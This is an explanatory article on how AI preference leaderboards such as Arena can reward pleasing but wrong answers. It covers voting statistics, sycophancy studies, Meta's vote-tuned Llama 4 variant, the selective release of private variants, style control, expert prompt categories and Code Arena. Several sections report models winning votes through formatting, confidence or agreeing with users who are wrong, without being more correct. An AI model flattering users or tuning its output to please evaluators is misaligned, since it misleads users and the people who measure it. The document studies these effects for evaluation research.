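# Leaderboard designs intended to resist rewarding pleasing but wrong answers

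## How a wrong answer wins votes on a preference leaderboard

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by people's choices between pairs of answers. Users type a question, read replies from two language models and pick the one they prefer, and a statistical model turns many thousands of these picks into a score for each system. The best known is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which later went by LMArena. Developers quote their Arena scores when they launch a model, and the press and investors follow the scores closely.

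Preference voting suits requests that have no answer key, such as a poem or a piece of advice. But voters choose the answer they like, and many do not check whether it is true. A false or unsound answer can therefore win on tone, confidence or formatting. One source of these pleasing but wrong answers is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, by flattering them or agreeing with their mistakes. Leaderboard operators have tried remedies such as harder prompts, expert raters, and correctness checks that supplement or replace the votes.

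### From prompt to score

A comparison on Arena is called a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the site reveals their names only after the vote. Votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the voter's four choices as model A, model B, a tie, or both bad. Of the 135,634 votes it analysed, from April to July 2025, 35.8% went to model A and 36.7% to model B, and the rest were "tie" or "both bad". The site never shows a reference answer, and voters do not have to look anything up.

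Arena converts the votes into Bradley–Terry scores, ratings fitted so that the difference between two models predicts how often one beats the other. In the usual Elo-style points, which follow the convention of chess ratings, the rule is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

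The leaderboard fits its ratings with logistic regression. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that created the leaderboard, represents each battle as a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The regression then finds the ratings that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the operator can set the average to 1000 or any other number.

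A simple table of win rates would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry method corrects for that but relies on some assumptions, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) spells out: the battles must be an unbiased sample, strength must be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and chains of battles must connect all the models. None of these assumptions concerns whether the answers are correct. A rating measures whatever makes voters choose a model, so it reflects correctness only as far as voters prefer correct answers.

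### How many voters have to notice

In a toy model invented here for illustration, voters choose between a true but plain answer and a false but polished one. A share d of voters, the detection rate, notice the error and vote for the true answer. The rest do not notice it and choose the polished answer with probability s. The false answer then wins (1 − d)s of the votes.

Suppose s is 0.7 and one voter in ten spots the error (d = 0.1). The false answer then wins 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the votes. A model that won votes at that rate across all its matchups with a rival would be rated about 92 points higher. The false answer keeps its lead until d reaches 1 − 1/(2s), or about 29% here.

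| Share of voters who notice the error (d) | False answer's votes and rating lead if s = 0.7 | The same if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70%, +147 points | 60%, +70 points |
| 10% | 63%, +92 points | 54%, +28 points |
| 20% | 56%, +42 points | 48%, −14 points |
| 30% | 49%, −7 points | 42%, −56 points |
| 50% | 35%, −108 points | 30%, −147 points |

The effect is smaller on real leaderboards, because most battles do not compare a false answer with a true one. If one battle in five did and the others were even, the 92 points would shrink to about 18, which is still enough to reorder models with similar scores.

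A designer can intervene in this model in three ways. Harder prompts or better raters might raise d. Removing style from the comparison would lower s. Adding a verdict that does not depend on voters would penalize a false answer even when no voter notices the error.

Voters who notice an error may forgive it if the rest of the answer is useful, so d should count only those who vote against the answer because of the error. Also, d and s are probably not independent, since the confidence that makes an answer attractive may make its mistakes harder to notice.

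### What the votes reward

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said also lowered it, but by much less.

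In a second experiment, they used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or confidently, then compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful annotation of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, and the researchers' annotations were not blind expert judgments. But in terms of the toy model, a confident tone seems to raise s and lower d.

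Later work on Arena's votes found that they favored factually correct answers only slightly, about as much as confident ones. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) took 10,000 English conversations from mid-2024 and used a language model to mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. It then measured how far the human votes agreed with those marks, on a scale where 0 means no relevant agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Admitting uncertainty or limitations scored −0.05, so voters slightly disfavored it. These results are correlations, and the marks for correctness are a model's opinion.

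Two studies found no sign that flattery itself wins votes from people. Liu (2026) ran a regression on about 98,000 Arena battles with eleven surface features and found that a sycophancy score did not help to predict the winner (p = 0.72), whereas word count and bold text did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a cleaner method. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, had a model rewrite each answer to be more fawning and agreeable while trying to leave the rest unchanged, and asked three people to judge each pair. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. LLM judges, meaning language models used in place of people to compare answers, preferred it in roughly 75 to 85% of cases. Replacing a leaderboard's voters with a model may therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that the voters did not have.

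Researchers at Meta, whose models Arena ranks, tested whether votes favour answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 12,759 Arena examples on how far each answer endorsed or challenged the user's claim, and on whether the claim was valid. The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%; in the remaining 51.8%, the two were equally agreeable. Where the answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time.

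Much of that is harmless. On valid factual claims, where agreement is correct, the gap between the two percentages was 14.2 points. But on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, it was 23.4 points, which implies that the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the pairs that differed. The gap was also wider on high-stakes claims, at 16.3 points, than on low-stakes ones, at 7.8.

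These results are consistent if praising users and agreeing with them affect votes differently. Praise alone wins few votes from people, but siding with users who are in the wrong seems to win many, and a count of flattering language could easily miss such agreement. However, the largest figure concerns moral judgements and does not necessarily apply to dates, doses or proofs. The Meta researchers also did not hold answer length or the model constant, as Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to doing, so other qualities of the winning answers may explain some of the gap.

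None of these studies measures d directly on Arena. That would require checking the answers behind real votes, as the data company Surge did in an audit of 500 votes.

### Building for the vote

The toy model also shows why a developer would work on polish first. Suppose a model gives a false, plain answer and its rival gives a true, equally plain one. With d at 10% and the other voters split evenly, the model wins 45% of the votes. Correcting the error raises that to 50%, a gain of about 35 rating points. Leaving the error in and adding polish, which usually takes less work, raises it to 63%, a gain of about 127 points.

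Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 gave a public example. In the launch text, which Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced, Meta credited its new Maverick model with an Arena score of 1417 but attached the number to an "experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Maverick that the public could download was a different model, and users soon noticed that its answers lacked the experimental version's emoji and exuberance.

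Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human preference, and it changed its policies. According to The Decoder (2025), the published battles showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Findeis and colleagues later gave the same prompts to the public, downloadable version and compared the two. On their scale from −1 to 1, the experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm, so it was wordier and more enthusiastic in almost every pair. AINews reported that when Arena scored the public version, it finished behind older rivals including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

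The Maverick episode shows that a developer can tune a model to voters' taste and then use the resulting score to advertise a different model. Nobody has shown that the experimental Maverick made more mistakes than the released version. The two may have differed in substance as well as style, and Meta described its aim as conversational quality, which is a legitimate goal.

A few weeks later Singh and colleagues described a less visible way to get a high score. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names and publishes scores only for versions that are later released publicly. The researchers collected battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. A developer who tests many variants and releases the highest scorer benefits from luck as well as merit, because luck affects every measured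 score and the highest of many is likely to have been helped by it.

In a test on the live site, two copies of the same model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. The second point is correct, since the margins were around 20 points either way. Arena also objected that the simulated gains in the paper rested on an arbitrary choice of spread. The paper reports those gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena's analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards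 zero as new votes arrive. Luck alone would produce a gain of about that size if each score had a standard error of about five points, since the best of 50 equal variants scores on average about 2.25 standard errors too high. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena has the stronger argument about luck, because new votes do correct for it, but they don't correct for voters' taste. If a developer picks, out of 27 variants, the one whose manner voters like best, that variant will keep winning for as long as voters like its manner. Arena wrote that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements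 to the model, but this assumes that whatever wins votes is an improvement, which is the point in doubt. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that Arena's first replies didn't address the cherry-picking at all, and asked it to publish how many variants were tested to get each top score.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer can gain by training on Arena conversations. When they raised the share of these conversations in the training mix from zero to 70%, a model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts scored by an LLM judge. The change did little for its performance on other tasks. Arena replied that a test with 500 fixed prompts and no human votes is not equivalent to its leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the result still suggests that a model can learn what a benchmark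 rewards without becoming more capable elsewhere.

### What style control removes

Arena's main statistical correction for these problems is style control, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024. It adds answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to the regression as four features. For each battle, the method divides the difference between the two answers on a feature by their sum and rescales the result. The regression then estimates how much each feature sways votes and separates that effect from the model's score. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 or less for the other three. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64%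 of the time. The experimental Maverick dropped under that version too.

Adjusting votes for style does not test whether an answer is true. If a false answer and a true one have the same length, markup and tone, the adjustment is zero and a vote for the false one counts in full. The adjustment can also remove credit that an answer deserves, since some answers are longer because they are more complete.

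In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard that the French government runs. In a regression that included all their features, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning (about 18 points), and the same increase in variety of vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds (about 27 points). Adjusting for everything they measured moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But when they compared the adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that it measured capability better than the raw one, and they recommend publishing the two side by side. Statistical adjustment after the vote lowers s but does not change d.

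### Who judges, on what, with what help, and for whose money

Four facts about a leaderboard largely determine how much room it leaves for a pleasing but wrong answer.

Results may depend on who judges, and Arena lets any visitor vote. On invalid moral claims, Arena's voters leaned towards the agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a lean of 2.3 points away from it on such claims in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by recruited annotators in five countries. Expertise appears to help only modestly. In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, Findeis and colleagues measured the pull towards wordier answers at 0.37 among non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 among experts.

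About 30% of the Arena prompts that Jung and colleagues studied concerned programming and AI, which gives some indication of who uses the site. More than a thousand were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner in 79% of the battles over these greetings, even though there was almost nothing to get wrong and they had little but manner to judge by.

An Arena voter can check an answer only by relying on what they already know and doing as much research as they think is worthwhile. Even the paid crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, who were explicitly told to look for errors, agreed with one another least about factual errors and most about refusals, which are obvious at a glance. Arena has since built a separate ranking that combines votes with checked claims.

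Visitors use Arena for free, and the company makes money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the annualized revenue from that service at $100 million in June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it was $30 million in January and that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. This income gives Arena a reason to please developers, who like being able to test their variants in private, but it does not prove that anyone manipulates scores.

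## Arena's hard-prompt and expert-prompt categories

Which prompts count is the easiest of these four things for a leaderboard to change. Arena does this with categories, which are separate rankings for prompts of one kind, such as mathematics or creative writing. Users still write prompts and vote as before. Arena then labels each prompt and refits the Bradley–Terry scores using only battles on prompts in the category.

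The Hard Prompts and Arena Expert categories include only demanding questions. If people who ask such questions know more than the average visitor, or read the answers more closely, they should be more likely to notice a false answer and vote against it. That would raise the detection rate d without Arena recruiting anyone.

Arena has millions of prompts, too many for people to sort. According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, simple rules identify code and languages, and a language model with a checklist handles the vaguer categories. To test a labelling model, Arena compares its labels with those of a reference model on a sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles. The creative-writing labeller found 96.6% of the prompts that the reference model had labelled creative, but a third of its picks were prompts that the reference model had labelled not creative. Category boundaries are therefore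 rough, and Arena checks them mostly against another model's labels.

### Hard Prompts and BenchBuilder

Arena launched its Hard Prompts category in May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how Arena used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to check more than a million prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. About 20% of the prompts met at least six criteria and counted as hard. "Hello" met none and "what is cake" met one. The model was used only to label prompts, and users' votes still decided which answers won.

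The new ranking differed noticeably from the old one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, had roughly matched an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but ranked well below it on the hard ones. At the same time, Arena thinned out its most repeated prompts, mostly greetings, which removed about 8.6% of all votes.

None of the seven criteria covers whether the user can check the answer. Li and colleagues give three example prompts that each meet six of the criteria. The first is a request for graphics code, which the user can run and inspect. The second is for a standard integral, which the user can look up in a textbook. The third is for a home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce, with precise amounts, and the user might not notice a wrong amount until the lettuce failed. The category treats all three alike, although d could be high for the first two and close to zero for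 the third.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, the same team's method for building a fixed test from the criteria. It starts with 200,000 Arena prompts, removes duplicates, longer conversations and non-English text, and sorts the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then scores each prompt on the seven criteria. BenchBuilder discards prompts that score below six and topics that average below five, then draws two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. In a check on 200 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time.

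The resulting 500 prompts form Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge instead of voters. The judge first works out its own solution, then compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model at a cost of about $20. The researchers reported a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. This is evidence that the test predicts votes, but it may also reproduce the voters' mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges also have their own bias toward flattery.

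The paper states that evaluating answers to such prompts "requires expert-level judgment" and that expert evaluation is ideal but too slow and costly. In the Hard Prompts category, the person who typed the question judges the answers, whether or not they are an expert.

### How a prompt counts as expert

Arena added a stricter category, Arena Expert, on 5 November 2025. According to the launch post, *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model, DeepSeek-v3-0324, reads the prompt but not the answers and decides whether the reasoning and framing look like those of an expert in the field. The category does not use the seven-point checklist. Arena tuned the model's instructions and validated them on a sample of its own data, but the post gives no error rate for the labels.

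About 5.5% of prompts qualify as expert. By then Hard Prompts had grown to about a third of all prompts, and 3.8% of prompts were in both categories, so roughly seven in ten expert prompts were also hard. The other expert prompts are typically advanced but not technical. One asks which communication failures and biases could have contributed to a rail accident after a track crew used an ambiguous phrase. Hard prompts that are not expert include a request for help with algae in an aquarium and a question about computing dates in Python.

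| | All prompts | Hard Prompts | Arena Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts, November 2025 | 100% | about 33% | 5.5% |
| Rule | none | at least six of seven criteria | a model judges the prompt's reasoning and framing |
| Score range of the top 30 models | 56 points | 66 points | 84 points |
| Implied win rate of 1st over 30th | 58% | 59% | 62% |

Smaller samples spread scores more by chance, so the score ranges in the table are adjusted for sample size. Arena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and 20 from the hard ones, each with as many votes as the Expert category, and averaged the results. The top models therefore differ more on expert prompts, but the wider range does not show that the ranking better reflects correctness, because scores would also spread out if voters strongly and consistently preferred one style of answer.

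The occupational categories, launched in the same post, sort prompts by subject. Arena adapted a classification of jobs from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into 23 fields and had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each prompt to none, one or several of them. Eight of the largest have their own rankings, including software, law and government, mathematics, and medicine and healthcare. Software and IT account for about 28% of prompts, writing and language for 25%, and the sciences for 17%.

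A field's ranking counts everyone who asks about the subject, so the medical ranking would include both a dermatologist and someone worried about a rash. This may explain why, in the launch results, GPT-4o scored highly in medicine and healthcare but lost more points than any other model Arena compared when the company moved from hard to expert prompts. Perhaps most medical questions on the site come from patients, who may value reassurance more than a specialist would, but Arena did not test this.

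### Whether the voters are experts

Arena gives different accounts of who writes the expert prompts. Its help page (2026) attributes them to "expert contributors", while its December 2025 analysis, *Studying the Frontier*, refers to "expert users". In the launch post, Arena more carefully describes the prompts as "estimated" to come from people at the forefront of their field, and concedes that labels from a language model will be looser and noisier than the work of hired experts.

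The launch post is the accurate account because it describes the method, which does not check a user's training or occupation. An expert prompt is an ordinary user's prompt that a language model classified as expert-like. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which records changes to the company's rankings, lists no later switch to recruited contributors.

On Arena, the person who writes a prompt also casts the vote, so an expert-sounding question is some evidence of an expert voter, but not strong evidence. One of Arena's examples of an expert prompt asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist, which an economics student might ask. Another is a long specification for a travel website with packing lists for 20 countries, including many technical targets that anyone could paste in. Some hard prompts may also come from students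 doing homework, who are poorly equipped to catch a confident mistake. Arena has noticed that the share of hard prompts rises during the school year and suggests that homework questions may be the reason.

Even experts often ask because they do not know the answer. One expert prompt asks for a probability to ten decimal places, and nobody can tell a correct answer from one that goes wrong at the sixth decimal without doing the calculation. In another, the user asks Arena's models to confirm that all organisms have exactly three kinds of ribosomal RNA, then retracts the claim and proposes a second generalisation. The user knows some biology, but a model that tends to agree still has two chances to please them by saying yes.

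Who the voters are seems to matter, apart from what they ask about. Scale Labs, part of a data company that runs a rival leaderboard, reports that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models for coding tasks. Arena Expert cannot isolate such differences because it has no record of which voters are engineers.

### What changed on expert prompts

For the December analysis, Arena compared each model's score on general prompts with its score on expert prompts, using scores from 1 December 2025 for 139 models rated at least 1300. It applied style control to the scores, so differences in length and formatting should not explain much of what it found.

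The most striking pair was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1. On general prompts, Opus scored 1460 and Grok 1465, so Grok would win 50.7% of battles between them. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, so Opus would win about 65%.

Arena also separated "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, from the rest. The median thinking model gained 15 points on expert prompts, and the median non-thinking model lost 9. A 24-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of battles, and there were large exceptions to this pattern. The non-thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained 85 points, while the thinking version gained about 52.

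Opus 4.5's rating is 85 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while Grok 4.1's is 25 points lower, so Opus improved by 110 points relative to Grok. The 85-point gain alone does not show that voters liked Opus better on expert prompts, because only differences between models' ratings are meaningful.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Arena had added Opus 4.5 to its text leaderboard only five days before the data was taken, and several recent models on the early November Expert ranking had margins of error between 25 and 36 points. If both scores had margins of 30, the gap could plausibly be from about 63 to 147 points, or a win rate of 59 to 70%. Opus 4.5 also had the largest gain of 139 models, so part of that gain was probably luck.

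In later votes, Opus 4.5 again did better against Grok 4.1 when the questions were more technical, although this comparison uses Arena's software category rather than Expert. On Arena's overall text ranking (2026) of 22 November 2026, newer models had pushed Opus down to 54th place and Grok to 69th. On Arena's software and IT ranking (2026) of the same day, which is based on more than three million votes, Opus was 45th and Grok 87th.

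Arena has since added newer models to the Expert ranking, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High in April 2026. The website traeai, in a summary of Arena's rankings, described GPT-5.5 High as exceptionally good on expert tasks and Meta's Muse Spark as weaker on them than overall. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking in November with 1527 points, but this doesn't show which model leads on expert prompts, since the two rankings can differ as much as they did for Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

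### Better judges or harder questions

Arena attributes the wider gaps to the higher standards experts have for these models. If so, expert voters would be penalizing errors that general voters don't. But a model can also drop on expert prompts because it makes more mistakes there, even if the voters are no better at spotting them.

The toy model shows why the scores cannot separate these explanations. Suppose that two models' answers are equally polished, so that voters who miss an error split evenly, and that battles in which both answers are true or both are false also split evenly. Then

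A's win rate = 50% + ½ × d × (A's accuracy − B's accuracy).

For Opus 4.5 to win 65% of its battles with Grok 4.1 in this way, d times the accuracy gap would have to be about 0.29. If every voter caught every error, a gap of 29 percentage points would be enough. If half of them did, the gap would have to be 59 points, and if fewer than 29% did, no gap could be large enough. The votes determine only the product, not d or the gap separately. A gap of 59 points between two leading models would be surprising, so other merits, such as depth, or some aspect of style that style control misses, probably also contributed.

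Several findings favour ability as the explanation. In the December analysis, Google's Gemma models, which are mostly small open models, lost the most, between 33 and 70 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 models gained points, while its GPT-4 family lost them. Small and old models are the most likely to fail at difficult tasks, regardless of who votes.

An experiment in the BenchBuilder paper supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues drew 50 prompts at each level of the seven-point score and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of a stronger and a weaker model. The stronger model's advantage grew as the prompts met more criteria. Harder prompts can therefore separate models even when the judge stays the same.

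Grok 4.1 fits this explanation less well. It was newer than Grok 4, but it lost 25 points on expert prompts, where Grok 4 had gained 22. This pattern would appear if Grok 4.1 owed part of its general score to a pleasing manner. It would also appear if the developer had improved the model for everyday conversation but not for mathematics, in which case voters may not have been fooled at all.

Arena also compared its Expert ranking with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, which relies on expert annotations. Five models can be matched across the two rankings, which disagree only on the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, two models four points apart on Arena. The launch post's other ranking, which gives equal weight to the eight largest occupational fields and does not select for expertise, disagrees with GDPval on three of the ten pairs if its chat version of GPT-4o is treated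 as the version OpenAI tested. This is weak evidence that expert prompts bring the votes closer to professional judgment, because there are only five models, their margins of error overlap, and greater ability on hard tasks would produce the same agreement.

Harder prompts may even lower d, because a mistake in a long proof is harder to find than a wrong capital city. Experts are more likely to notice errors, but Arena has not measured whether this outweighs the added difficulty among its users. Expertise alone would probably not stop style from influencing votes, given how much the experts in MultiPref favoured wordier answers.

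Specialists could test directly whether d differs between expert and general prompts. Arena released 5,000 expert conversations with the launch post. Specialists could mark the answers true or false and count how often voters chose a true answer over a false one, then do the same for a sample of general prompts in the same fields. Comparing errors of similar difficulty would help separate the effect of the voters from that of the questions.

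### What the filter discards

The method is cheap to run. Arena pays no raters, and labelling 200,000 prompts with BenchBuilder cost about $500 using GPT-4-Turbo and would have cost about $45 using Llama-3-70B. New prompts arrive every day, so the ranking does not become outdated as a fixed test would.

The main drawback is that filtering leaves fewer votes. Arena Expert discards 94.5% of prompts, and on the day of its launch Arena's *Text Arena* page (2025) showed 209,178 votes in the category, spread over 213 models. The top model had 1503 points from 562 votes, with a margin of 26 points either way. In the top 30 that Arena published with the launch post, margins ran from 12 to 36 points, and the leader's range overlapped or touched those of the next eight models. Differences as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 are still clear with such margins, but the order of neighbouring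 models is often uncertain.

The category also covers a narrower range of chatbot uses. Software remains the largest field among expert prompts, but mathematics moves up to second and engineering becomes more prominent. Everyday advice mostly drops out, probably along with most personal quarrels, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that siding with a user in the wrong was rewarded most. A model could therefore be sycophantic about people's private lives and lose little on the Expert ranking.

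Since May 2026 Arena has had a second source of votes, which may ease the shortage. It turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and these lean towards longer and harder prompts, according to Arena's changelog. Users showed two new biases in these votes, favouring the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects in the regression and removes them from the scores, much as it does for style.

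## WebDev Arena: voting on websites that run

In WebDev Arena, which Arena launched in December 2024, two models each build a website, and the user tries both before voting. Voters can find errors by using the websites, while on expert prompts they still have to find them by reading.

In a battle, as Arena describes it, a user asks for a web application, such as a simple chess game, and two anonymous models write the code. Arena runs each program in its own virtual machine and displays the two side by side. The user clicks, types or plays in both, then votes. The voting options and scoring are the same as on the text leaderboard.

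Every model received the same instructions, which were to act as an expert in React, a common toolkit for web interfaces, and as a great designer. The model had to put the whole program in one file, make it interactive, and keep colours and spacing consistent. When the leaderboard was new, Willison (2024) remarked in *WebDev Arena* that the result was really a test of React and two other tools, TypeScript and Tailwind.

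Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that users also see programs with errors. In Arena's first analysis, 18% of votes were "both bad", often because the code did not compile or needed a software library that failed to install. Ties, including "both bad" votes, made up 26% of votes, compared with 35% on the text leaderboard, so voters picked a winner more often when they could run the answers.

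### From WebDev Arena to Code Arena

In November 2025 Arena rebuilt the system as Code Arena, which InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* (2025) described as a test of building complete applications. Models used to write a program in one go, but in Code Arena they work as agents that plan, then create, read and edit files over many steps, and the user can ask for changes along the way. Arena logs every action and renders the application while the model builds it.

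Arena says voters assess "functionality, usability, and fidelity as well as design, taste, and aesthetics". Each voter combines all of these into a single choice, so the vote does not record whether an application won because it worked better or looked better. The new ranking started from zero because Arena did not want to mix votes from two systems.

Published descriptions differ on where the WebDev ranking now belongs. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls it a subset of Arena's text leaderboard, but Arena's own pages list it under Code Arena. In June 2026, Arena (2026) described it as covering front-end tasks (the part of a website that people see and operate), including multi-step work by agents. It then had 391,241 votes on 90 models. Arena ranks websites built from an image separately, and in February 2026 it also had a separate ranking for HTML (Arena, 2026). Arena was still adding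 models to "Code Arena: WebDev" in October.

Arena has since analysed more than 250,000 prompts and divided the ranking into seven overlapping categories. The largest, at about 29% of prompts, contains requests to imitate a known site or product. Others include games, simulations, dashboards, and consumer applications such as booking services. Arena plans to break results down further by whether the program ran successfully and how good it looked, which would help separate function from appearance.

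### What running the code reveals

Even users who cannot program will notice a dead button the first time they click it, whereas a false date in a paragraph looks the same as a true one. Running the product should therefore raise the detection rate d, at least for faults in the features that users try.

Evidence for this comes from BigCodeArena, a research platform that Zhuo, Jin and colleagues opened in February 2025 (*BigCodeArena*, 2025). Over five months, users compared pairs of programs written by ten models in ten programming languages. The platform ran both programs and showed the results only when both had finished, so that a faster model gained no advantage. Users could operate the programs and edit the code. The researchers collected 14,123 conversations and based their ranking on 4,731 votes, all from conversations in which the code had run.

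They then asked 15 language models to predict these votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with the results of running the code, such as screenshots and error messages. Thirteen of the 15 predicted better with the results. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best performer, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. The two that got worse were both versions of InternVL3. Voters were evidently responding to something that is hard to see in the code, but it could be function or appearance, since a screenshot shows both.

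Two experienced programmers also re-judged 470 of the comparisons without seeing the original votes. They had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. Votes that users cast after trying the programs therefore matched an expert's preference about as often as another expert's did. However, the researchers had recruited 15 volunteer experts to help collect votes, so some of the original voters were not ordinary users. The two programmers also judged by preference, without testing the programs against a specification.

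*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that asks programmers to vote on code without first trying it. While a programmer types, two models each suggest how the code should continue, and accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for it. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, with a median time to vote of seven seconds.

Copilot Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most of the fixed coding benchmarks its researchers compared it with. BigCodeArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, one of the same benchmarks. This is weak evidence that running code brings votes closer to correctness. Each platform ranked only ten models, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance, and the Copilot Arena researchers attribute their low correlations to their users' more varied and realistic tasks.

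A newer study, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), uses votes from Code Arena itself. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Arena, had an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, predict the vote in 6,858 battles with a clear winner. It was right 65.6% of the time from the code alone. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of an AI agent trying out each website raised it to 69.1%. Random guessing would score 50%, so most of the judge's advantage came from the code, and the screenshot added slightly more than the agent's trial did. Another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did no better with the extra evidence.

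The same team tested function separately on 412 requirements for computer games, such as that the player can stand on platforms. Human annotators had checked whether each one worked. A judge that only read the code was right 77.0% of the time, and one that also had a record of play was right 81.6% of the time. Both scores are close to the 78% a judge would get by calling every requirement broken, since 323 of them were. A repair experiment gives stronger evidence. An agent that could try out the game between attempts fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for an agent that could only reread the code.

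Running software therefore exposes faults that reading misses, at least to an AI agent. None of these studies had people judge the same programs with and without running them, so the rise in d among voters has not been measured. Arena could measure d directly by breaking one feature in a copy of a working application, pairing the copy with the original, and counting how many users vote for the original.

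### Two booking pages and a two-minute trial

Users usually try the programs only briefly. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 5,557 sessions and found that users spent 30 seconds or less with the running program in 72% of them and more than two minutes in only 5.5%. An average session with a React application involved about six clicks and twelve key presses.

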